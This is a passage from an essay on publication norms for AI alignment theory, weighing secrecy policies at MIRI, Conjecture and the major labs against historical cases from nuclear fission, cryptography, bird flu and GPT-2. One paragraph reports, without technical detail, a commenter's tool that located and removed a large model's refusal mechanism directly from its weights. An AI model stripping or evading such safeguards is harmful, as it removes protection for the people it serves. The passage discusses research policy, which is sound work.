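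One of their examples is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Models that classify images more accurately also tend to be better at this, so a higher detection score may show only that the model is better in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of accuracy normally comes with 0.8 points of detection:

| Model | Accuracy | Detection score | Score expected from accuracy | Extra safety gain |
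|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| With a targeted method | 76 | 66 | 60 | 6 |
| With a general improvement | 82 | 66 | 64.8 | 1.2 |

Both changes raise detection by six points, but most of the second gain would have come anyway as models improved. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same reasoning to truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by knowing more, which is a capability, or by being more honest about what it knows. They advise safety researchers to work on honesty and on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

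They also answer the objection that some safety problems can only be studied in more capable systems. They say that there are plenty of neglected problems to work on now, and that safety researchers can leave building stronger systems to the rest of the field and study those systems once they exist.

The test works well for a method that someone can add to a model and switch off, but it is much harder to apply to a theorem. Cohen and colleagues described how existing training behaves and did not change any model, so both scores would have been zero. Their finding had been public for years before there was an application to measure.

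A theorist could test the most obvious application before publishing, perhaps by using the theory to set the learning rate in small models of several sizes. If the theory saved more compute in larger models, that would be a strong reason to hold the result back. But the theorist would then have done part of the labs' work for them, and would need to keep the experiments private as well. The test would also miss any application the theorist hadn't thought of.

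Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that researchers shouldn't have to show a direct link between their work and a specific failure, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes. This helps theorists, whose contributions to safety are nearly always indirect. But anyone who counts indirect contributions to safety should also count indirect contributions to capabilities, and benchmark scores don't measure either kind.

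### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers at Timaeus thought that alignment and capabilities work used essentially the same methods and differed mainly in the choice of training data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, including Murfet and Hoogland, treat that choice as central to alignment, and in a talk, Hoogland looked forward to precise control over both the capabilities and the values of AI systems. On this view, deciding whether to publish a theory requires asking who will use it first and on what data, because classifying it as safety or capabilities work won't settle the question.

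The groups doing this work have also become much larger. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that Timaeus researchers and members of AISI's alignment team had founded a nonprofit, Sequent (since renamed Resolution), because they believed alignment was "not on track". Resolution hopes to speed up its research by automating it. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives Resolution's budget as more than a thousand times the $142,000 Timaeus started with in 2023. The argument that safety researchers are too few to affect capabilities was more convincing when these groups were smaller, although the frontier labs still have far more money.

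The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has an even more ambitious plan, which its executive director, Paul Christiano, describes in *Returning to ARC* (2026). ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave in training, use them to predict behaviour in new situations, and then train against the predicted failures. Currently, the only way to find out how often a model solves a given kind of problem is to run it and count. ARC hopes to calculate the answer from the model's workings with less compute.

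A reader objected that this was "clearly dual use" because anyone who can find a greatly compressed explanation of how an AI performs a mental feat can probably build an AI that performs it more efficiently. Christiano's answers to other questions suggest a somewhat different danger. ARC expects a computer to find the explanations by gradient descent, does not plan to discard fine detail, and doubts that the explanation of a chess program would let anyone teach a person the rules of chess. An engineer probably couldn't use such an explanation to design a smaller model. But a way to predict performance with little compute would help a lab compare designs, and a training objective that controls behaviour in new situations would be valuable to any developer.

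Christiano also estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If losing a month of preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, as in the invented example earlier, that reduction would offset as much as four months of acceleration. This estimate covers the whole programme, and the benefit of publishing any one part of it is smaller and depends on how much outsiders contribute.

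ARC evidently expects outside researchers to contribute, because it publishes its technical progress and has opened a public contest to improve its estimation algorithms. The contest uses simple, untrained networks with random weights, so the entries are still far from explaining a frontier model. Publishing at this stage fits Bostrom's suggestion of being open early and closed later, but to know when to stop publishing, ARC would have to notice when its methods began to work on trained networks of useful size.

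One commenter on Christiano's post had already chosen to share their work only privately. They described a tool that calculates each component's contribution to a network's output directly from the weights, and reported using it to find and remove the part of a large model that refuses harmful requests. They kept the code private because of what it could do, but said any ARC member with half an hour to spare could ask to see it. This allowed ARC to check whether the tool worked, while other interpretability researchers had only the commenter's description.

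## Lab policies and the accounts of people who worked under them

Some organisations have replaced case-by-case judgements with standing rules about what their staff may publish. Their motives and the effects differ. A company that withholds a training technique from its competitors will normally keep using it to build stronger models, while a nonprofit that withholds the same technique for safety has no product to put it in.

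### MIRI's rule and what came of it

MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected safety benefit.

MIRI was trying to find clear concepts for problems that nobody could yet state precisely, and it couldn't tell whether success would also help capabilities. It illustrated the difficulty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want to spread a result like that as widely as possible. Probability theory alone doesn't enable a computer to recognise a cat in a picture, but it was central to the discovery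 of machine learning. A similar insight might lead to new capabilities five or ten years later. Since MIRI couldn't predict which kind of result it would find, it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

MIRI conceded that this argument is weaker if AGI is close, because an abstract insight then has little time to affect capabilities. But its staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and MIRI did not want a policy that was safe only if the shorter estimates were right.

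MIRI also wanted the new rule to make its researchers' work easier. Several had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside. Under the rule, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only when someone wanted to release it. They would also spend less time writing explanations, which MIRI thought would benefit few outsiders at that stage.

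MIRI expected the rule to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting, raising money and getting outside criticism would be harder, and other researchers would miss what they might have learned from its work. It still expected the rule to speed up its research considerably.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed", partly because it was moving too slowly. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Secrecy might have hurt the execution, but nobody ran the same project in the open for comparison. At least one expected drawback of secrecy, trouble raising money, did not appear that year, since donors had already given MIRI about $6.4 million.

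The project's failure is also weak evidence about the risks of publishing training theory, because MIRI was looking for foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent. MIRI kept most of the work private even after losing hope in it, so outsiders can't judge whether any of it was dangerous to publish. It changed direction in 2023 and expected policy and communications to take priority over research from then on (MIRI, 2024).

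Thomas Kwa worked on a small MIRI team from September 2022 to September 2023 and described the experience in a dialogue, *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Soares mentored the team but withheld most of the detailed models behind his advice because they were close to capabilities insights. The team could share its own ideas freely but needed approval to pass on anything that came from Soares.

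The team's project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so nearly all their ideas drew on it. Before sharing an idea, they would have needed a long conversation about which other ideas it came from, and this discouraged them from sharing anything. By another account, the agreement left decisions about what to share to the team leader's judgement, though perhaps not everyone on the team understood this.

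When the team eventually discussed its work with another alignment researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if they had talked earlier. Kwa concluded that the team had been too cautious. A breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so they could have worked in public until they had impressive results and then gone private. This applies Bostrom's suggestion of being open early and closed later to a single project. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience, a shortage of concrete problems to work on and difficulty communicating with Soares, so better feedback might not have saved the project.

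The team's fear was that Soares's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up capabilities there. A rough estimate made after the project gave a 15% chance that this way of thinking was useful at all. If it was, it had perhaps a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if they talked to many people without publishing:

| Chance that the ideas are useful | Risk if careful | Risk if talking widely | Added by talking |
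|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (after the project) | 2% | 7.5% | 5 points |
| 45% (earlier view) | 7% | 22.5% | 16 points |

While the team kept its methods private, it was about three times as confident in them as it was later, which made talking about them look three times as risky. Outside criticism might have lowered that confidence sooner, but the team avoided it because of the risk. A theorist who withholds a result can easily get into the same position.

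### Conjecture's three tiers

Conjecture, an AI alignment company, wrote a much more detailed policy and published it so that others could hold the company to it and adopt something similar. The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, not information that would merely embarrass the company. Its examples include code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a specific theory that leads to such techniques. Conjecture would even hide its interest in a published technique, because revealing that interest might draw other people's attention to the technique.

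Conjecture classes every project as secret, private or public. Each secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, and they may discuss it only with each other, except for details they have all agreed to release more widely. Staff may share private information with whole groups, such as the staff of another alignment organisation, but nobody may post it on a public forum. Conjecture advises staff to use the private category sparingly because its boundaries are vague. Staff may share public information with anyone, and the company assumes that doing so is irreversible.

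Conjecture's reason for keeping lists short is the same arithmetic as in the unilateralist's curse. A secret survives only if everybody keeps it:

| Chance that each person keeps it | Survives among 5 people | Survives among 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

The figures for 30 people are Conjecture's own. Even if every employee is 95% reliable, telling the whole company makes a leak likely.

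Under Conjecture's infohazard policy, any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities started as secret. Anyone could ask for a project to be made secret, and the infohazard coordinator, who was also the company's leader, had to justify a refusal. Moving a project from secret to private required the agreement of the coordinator and every project member. Making it public required the agreement of every member and the approval of a strong majority of a group of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Christiano, among others, for this group.

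These rules make it much easier to withhold a result than to release it, because one member's mistaken objection is enough to block a harmless publication before the outside reviewers see it. The reviewers correct a weakness of MIRI's rule, since people who don't work on a project are more likely to notice that its idea is old or doesn't work. But they are consulted only at the last step, when the members already want to publish, so a project that stays secret may never get an outside opinion.

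Conjecture recognised that ideas are harder to contain than software. It prefers to restrict access to whole projects or code repositories, because nobody can keep track of hundreds of separate insights. This suits a company whose employees work on separate programs, but it works less well for theory, because a theorist who learns in a secret project that curvature limits the learning rate will still know it when they move to a public one.

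Under Conjecture's policy, staff, including senior leaders, lose their jobs if they deliberately leak information. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate. If the coordinator is the suspect, the next person in a fixed order decides. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, especially in the first few months, and to review the policy every quarter.

Staff may say that they are working on something secret, but ideally nobody without a need to know should learn how many secret projects exist or who is on them. This makes it practically impossible for an outsider to tell how well the policy works. The published document describes what Conjecture intended to do, but checking the results would require knowing how many projects began as secret, how many of those turned out to be harmless, and how long it took to release them. The policy discourages staff from revealing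 even the first number.

Critics of similar secrecy at MIRI objected that knowing who has a secret project reveals almost nothing about the technology, and that a competitor would learn more from published papers. Defenders of the secrecy answered that an organisation has to set its rules before it has a dangerous secret, because afterwards may be too late. That is a good reason to agree on a procedure early, but it doesn't explain why colleagues should hide their involvement from each other.

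### Secrecy without feedback

Some people who have worked in the alignment community think norms of this kind do more harm than good. One researcher believed in them when joining the field but came to oppose them after seeing them in practice. In this researcher's experience, someone who thinks an idea is dangerous often doesn't test it, because testing would be capabilities work, and doesn't search the literature carefully, because they don't plan to pursue it. So they go on believing the idea is new and powerful. Several times, the researcher was eventually told a supposedly dangerous idea and recognised it as a method that had been public for years and had produced mixed results.

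A gap in the literature is also weaker evidence of novelty than it seems, because journals and conferences rarely publish failures. Several doctoral students may have already tried and abandoned an obvious idea that appears in no paper.

The critic thinks social incentives make this worse. People claim to hold dangerous knowledge too often, because the claim makes them seem both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check it. Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank. A leader can also deflect questions by saying that the reasons for a decision are too dangerous to share, and a dishonest one can use the same excuse to stop employees from comparing what they know.

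To prevent this, the critic would call something an infohazard only if there is strong empirical evidence that it advances capabilities substantially more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, works on real systems at scale, isn't already known to the machine learning community, and has no particular use for safety. The critic accepts that someone who found a completely new way to train models a hundred times faster should generally keep it to themselves.

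The third condition is easy to accept, since withholding something everyone knows achieves nothing. The first would rule out most theory papers, because the earlier estimates suggest that a typical result speeds up progress by days at most.

The second condition is harder to meet before publication. Theorists seldom have the computing power to test a result at scale, and a gain that looks small in a small model can be much larger in a big one. Proof at scale usually comes from the labs after the theorist has published, so this condition works better for companies than for academics.

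The fourth condition exempts every mixed-value result. It would allow a researcher to publish a law that cut the cost of training by two-thirds if it also had a modest use in interpretability. On the estimates given earlier, such a law would have to save safety researchers almost six months to be worth publishing, even if they were as likely to benefit as the labs. It seems better to weigh a safety use against the acceleration than to treat it as an automatic exemption.

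The argument about feedback is stronger, and Kwa's experience supports it. The evidence about exaggerated claims is more selective, because people are more willing to reveal a secret when they no longer think it dangerous. The ideas the critic eventually heard were therefore probably less powerful than those that stayed hidden. The people who write about secretive organisations may also not be typical of those who worked there, since some former employees are still bound by confidentiality and those who had no complaints have less reason to write.

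The complaint that withholding wastes good ideas is weaker if so many people are working on capabilities that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Withholding then only loses the author the credit and delays the result for safety researchers by a few months. But it also prevents little harm, for the same reason, and if everyone withholds on these grounds, nobody publishes. MIRI had noticed a related problem in 2018, which was that the longer it held a result, the more likely others were to spend time finding it again.

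Waiting makes most sense for a result that mainly helps capabilities, since the author gives up little by letting someone else release it. It makes less sense for a result that mainly helps safety, because far fewer researchers work on safety and someone else would take longer to find the same result.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This forecast set no criteria for what to withhold and didn't name anyone to decide.

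In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive set out a newer list of commitments in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It covers democratisation, empowerment, prosperity, resilience and adaptability, but has no principle about publishing research. Altman now thinks the company's worry about releasing GPT-2 was misplaced, though it led OpenAI to its strategy of releasing systems gradually and learning from how people use them. He also promises to be open about how the company's operating principles change. When OpenAI disclosed its pretraining loss that November, it gave safety as a reason for publishing more, whereas the Charter had given it as a reason for publishing less.

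Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) that it generally does not publish its capabilities research, because it does not want to speed up progress in capabilities. This is the clearest safety motive that any of the three companies has given. But the policy is hard to apply to a result that helps both safety and capabilities, because someone has to decide whether a theory of training counts as capabilities research.

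A safety motive is also hard to verify from outside when it coincides with a commercial one. Anthropic sells access to its models, so keeping a training method private gives it an advantage over competitors. Its publication list would look the same whether it withheld the method for safety or purely for profit. The list doesn't show how much the company withheld either. If a lab published 40 papers last year and 20 this year, it may have blocked 20, or its researchers may have worked on products instead of writing papers.

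At Google DeepMind, the reported motive was mainly commercial. *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) summarises a Financial Times article from that spring. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, and that the aim was to protect the company's lead in AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the changes included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

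An embargo like this is a form of staged release. It delays a rival by at most six months, and by less if the rival would have found the technique sooner. DeepMind can use the technique in the meantime, so if it is the leading lab, the embargo preserves its lead without slowing the frontier. Bostrom thought such a lead could give a careful developer time to make its system safe. Safety researchers outside the company also have to wait six months.

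The Financial Times also reported that the new process made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in the company's products. Outsiders especially need such work to judge whether a model is safe. MIRI and Conjecture wrote their rules to stop the spread of methods for building stronger systems, but a company protecting its commercial interests may also withhold safety findings.

In August 2026, Nolan reported for Fortune that the tighter rules had coincided with a loss of research staff. Nolan cited figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical workers through public information. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Its share of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers suggested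 that the publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists.

This is only a correlation, and five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including generous offers from rivals, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 were suddenly asked to build products. That change could have led scientists to leave even if DeepMind had not changed its publication rules.

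Where researchers went also suggests that publication rules were not the main reason they left. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before the report, 25% went to Anthropic, the most popular choice, and 14% to OpenAI. Researchers who wanted above all to publish their methods would be unlikely to choose Anthropic. Some may still have left in order to publish, perhaps to join universities or start their own companies, but the figures don't separate them from the rest. The report is weak evidence that a lab would lose staff by adopting stricter publication rules.

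### What machine learning researchers thought in 2019

The people who write these policies are a small part of the field. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had presented papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. Of the 3,030 people contacted in September and October 2019, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Their answers are now mainly of historical interest, because they gave them three years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages.

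In the survey, 59% of respondents agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that companies, governments and universities should practise pre-publication review, and a third disagreed. The survey defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing a piece of work. The question didn't ask whether supporters would accept a decision to withhold the work.

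Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. A score of 5 meant that researchers must share it every time, 4 that they need a very strong reason not to, and 3 that the field should encourage sharing:

| Part of the research | Average score |
|---|---|
| General description of the methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of the methods | 4.52 |
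| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

84% of respondents thought researchers must always share the general description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same of the trained model. They were most willing to let researchers withhold what is easiest to control. A theory paper consists almost entirely of methods and results, which respondents thought researchers should nearly always share, so someone who keeps a theorem private breaks a much stronger norm than a company that keeps its model weights private.

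In 2019, researchers who knew more about AI safety, or who wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to support pre-publication review of risks. The differences were modest, at roughly 0.15 to 0.25 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Neither group differed significantly from other respondents in how openly they thought researchers should share their work.

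## Historical cases of withheld and staged research

Scientists in most fields expect each other to share methods and results, but some have made exceptions for findings they thought dangerous. Physicists did so with nuclear fission, virologists with bird flu, OpenAI with GPT-2 and, in 2026, two AI companies with weaknesses in encryption. These cases give some idea of how long a theorist could keep a result private and what the delay might achieve.

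### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

In January 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had already been thinking about nuclear energy and secrecy for more than five years, which nobody else had done, according to Weart in *Scientists with a secret*. On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, proposing that physicists in Britain, France and America publish nothing on the subject if fission did release extra neutrons.

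In March, Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's experiments in New York showed that about two neutrons were released for each one absorbed, and Joliot's team found much the same. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, records that Fermi wanted to publish while Szilard and Edward Teller did not. Fermi agreed to follow the majority, much as Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity recommends, but within a day or two the group learned that Joliot's team had already published.

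Szilard's circle tried again that spring with the help of Niels Bohr. Leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing, but Joliot refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, suggests he did so because a journal had already published one American letter, which was sent in before everyone had joined the agreement. That April, Joliot's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and within days two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible nuclear explosive. Publication continued freely for about another year.

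The war made agreement easier. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, a member of the French team recalls that the team's last open paper appeared in about September 1939. In April 1940, Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed about fission. The system was voluntary and had gaps at first. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard whether to withhold a letter to a journal about getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium, and then held it back. In June, the same journal printed the discovery of element 93, which pointed towards the same route to a bomb.

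The most important secret may have been a measurement of how much graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Szilard suggested graphite in July 1939, and in spring 1940 the Columbia University group measured its absorption and found it encouragingly low. Szilard wanted to keep the figure secret. Fermi disliked the idea, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, decided against publication and Fermi complied. The figure was not published until after the war.

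In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made a similar measurement and got a discouraging result. The German programme then relied on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway. In the usual telling, Bothe made a mistake that Fermi's figure would have exposed.

Historians and physicists now dispute this story. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), by researchers led by Patrick Park at Princeton, argues that giving up graphite was a deliberate and reasonable choice. They found that both sides used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which undermined all the wartime measurements. They think the Americans succeeded because they could make graphite from exceptionally pure petroleum coke, while Bothe's graphite contained too much boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime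 nuclear program* adds that equally pessimistic tests discouraged both Bothe and Fermi in January 1941. Others defend Bothe differently, concluding that his experiment was sound and that a reactor built with his graphite would have worked.

These accounts can't all be right about the graphite, but they all make secrecy look less decisive. If Park and colleagues are correct, knowing Fermi's figure would not have given Germany purer graphite. German physicists might still have learned from it that purer graphite was worth paying for, so secrecy may have helped, though nobody has shown that it did.

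Secrecy also alerted a Soviet physicist to the American bomb project. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

The graphite figure resembles the fitted constant of a scaling law, because both are expensive to measure and easy to send in a letter. But a recipient of the graphite figure still needed extremely pure graphite to build a reactor, perhaps 50 tons of it by Szilard's estimate. A frontier lab that learned a better constant would already have the chips to use it.

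### Cryptography in the 1970s

For most of the twentieth century, governments did nearly all serious research on codes. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical version, now called RSA. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that such work would help foreign governments hide their messages.

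In July 1977, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineers' association organising cryptography conferences, warning that presenting cryptographic work could break arms export rules. The NSA said that Meyer had acted alone. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Hellman presented two students' papers for them, and MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for some months. In 1978, the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but lifted it within weeks after protests.

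None of this kept the main ideas private. The RSA paper appeared in a journal in February 1978. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise, and in 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Authors could ignore the agency's advice, and many did not take part. The arrangement probably did more to calm the dispute than to restrict the mathematics, and it gradually fell out of use.

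Privately circulated research can leak. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students whose papers Hellman had presented. Xerox agreed, but a reviewer passed the paper to an activist, who posted it online.

Two other secrets from the period lasted longer because the people who knew them worked for organisations used to keeping secrets. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found what is essentially RSA in 1973. GCHQ did not disclose his work until 1997, although researchers outside the agency had found the same idea by 1977.

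The other secret was a way to learn about a cipher's key by tracking how small differences in the input change the output. IBM's researchers knew this method by 1974 and kept it private after discussions with the NSA. IBM designed its new cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, to resist the attack, which protected millions of people before the method was public. Eli Biham and Shamir published the same method in 1990.

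These cases resemble a theorem about training because using the ideas required neither uranium nor a large computer. The secrets lasted 4 and 16 years, which suggests that how long a mathematical secret lasts depends heavily on how many people are looking for it. Very few academics were trying to break ciphers in 1974, whereas thousands of people now study how networks train.

### Cryptography in 2026

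In 2026, Anthropic published one set of findings openly, staged the release of a second, and kept a third private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use. In November, the company published results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some newer encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic first showed these results to outside cryptographers and the US government.

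Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

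The statement did not mention a pause in research, but journalists had already reported one. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the labs and the government had been discussing the problem since the summer, and that the government asked the labs to stop. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. According to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic had been holding back since October, Google nearly halted its cryptography research in November, and OpenAI also paused. The NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see important findings first.

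Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts part of this approach. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that discoveries threatening systems in use need careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to prepare. Goldwasser opposes slowing the research itself, because people trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article states.)

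The two companies' separate discoveries support Goldwasser's point about containment. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Geo News, expects foreign companies to do the research Americans can't: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the unnamed sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right, the pause used up almost two-thirds of the lead, though the lead in code-breaking may differ from the lead in general ability.

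However, there is a good case for delay in this episode. The new encryption standards already exist, and organisations need time to install them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems in several years, but now plan to do it in the first half of 2027. A few months of secrecy could therefore protect a lot of information, even if somebody else finds the same weaknesses next year. Secrecy can't protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already collected, if they will still be sensitive when the adversary learns how to read them.

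The government also had to warn people without telling attackers where to look. Its guidance told operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, was more explicit. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, is affected. That advice could help a bank decide what to replace, but it could also help a rival choose what to attack. Rumours had started even earlier, and Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading a prediction by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the labs were probably withholding such discoveries.

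A theorist's position is similar in that the secret is mathematics, several capable groups may find it, and even a hint is useful. But delay is less attractive for the theorist, because training theory has no remedy comparable to a new encryption standard, which removes most of the harm from a weakness in the old one.

Some attacks are also easier to confirm than a claim about training. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone could test the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. The AES attack is harder to check because it only speeds up an existing approach. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts still have to decide whether the theorem means what people think it means. For a theorem about training, they also have to check whether the result holds for large models, since a correct proof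 about a simplified network doesn't show that a large model will be cheaper to train.

### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's version needed as few as five protein changes. Both teams wanted to know which changes to watch for in nature. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

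In December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to publish the conclusions of the flu research without the methods and mutations that would let others repeat it. People with a good reason to see the missing details would receive them separately. The board could only recommend this, but the journals delayed publication. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on such experiments, which eventually lasted about a year.

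The redaction plan failed because of legal obstacles and because nobody had a workable system for deciding who should receive the details. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing in full after a further delay. In March, the advisory board reviewed revised versions of the papers. It supported Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about five and six months after the board's request.

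Those months gave the researchers time to explain their findings better, including that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and gave the US government time to write a policy for reviewing similar research. The moratorium also gave other governments time to set their own safety conditions. No vaccine came out of this period. A review system set up before the experiments would have provided these benefits with less disruption.

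The list of mutations is as easy to send as a formula, but using it required a secure laboratory, virus samples and people skilled in handling them. These requirements probably did more to limit misuse than the temporary redaction did. The case for publication was stronger than for most results about training neural networks, because public health workers in many countries could look for the mutations in wild birds. A theorist who can name only three people likely to use a result for safety can send it to them instead of publishing it.

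### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is the only one of these cases in which the withheld item was an AI model. The company itself decided on the delay. In February 2019, it published a paper describing the method and released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (another word for weights), but kept the larger versions and the training data private:

| Date in 2019 | Version released | Days since the previous release |
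|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | – |
| 3 May | 355 million | 78 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 109 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 77 |

Between releases, OpenAI watched for signs that people were misusing the smaller versions or planning to, and gave several universities early access to the larger ones. A group at Cornell asked people how credible they found the generated text. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million version 6.72, which suggested that releasing the largest version would add little danger. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output. By November, the company reported no strong evidence of misuse.

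Outsiders built models of the same size before OpenAI released its full model. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later led Conjecture, announced one and planned to release it, but decided against it after discussions that included OpenAI. In August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. By then OpenAI had kept the full model to itself for about six months, and withholding it for another 11 weeks achieved very little.

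The delay produced some useful research on detection, but it is hard to show that it prevented harm. Although no misuse was observed, perhaps few people would have misused the model even if OpenAI had released it in February.

OpenAI could release GPT-2 in stages because each size was a separate file, and it could learn from the smaller ones how people would use the larger ones. Theoretical results are rarely so easy to split up. If a theorist publishes a scaling law fitted on small models and withholds the constants for large ones, a lab can use the published form of the law and fit the constants itself. More importantly, the GPT-2 paper had already described the method, and OpenAI was withholding the larger trained models, which a theory paper doesn't have.

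### How the cases compare

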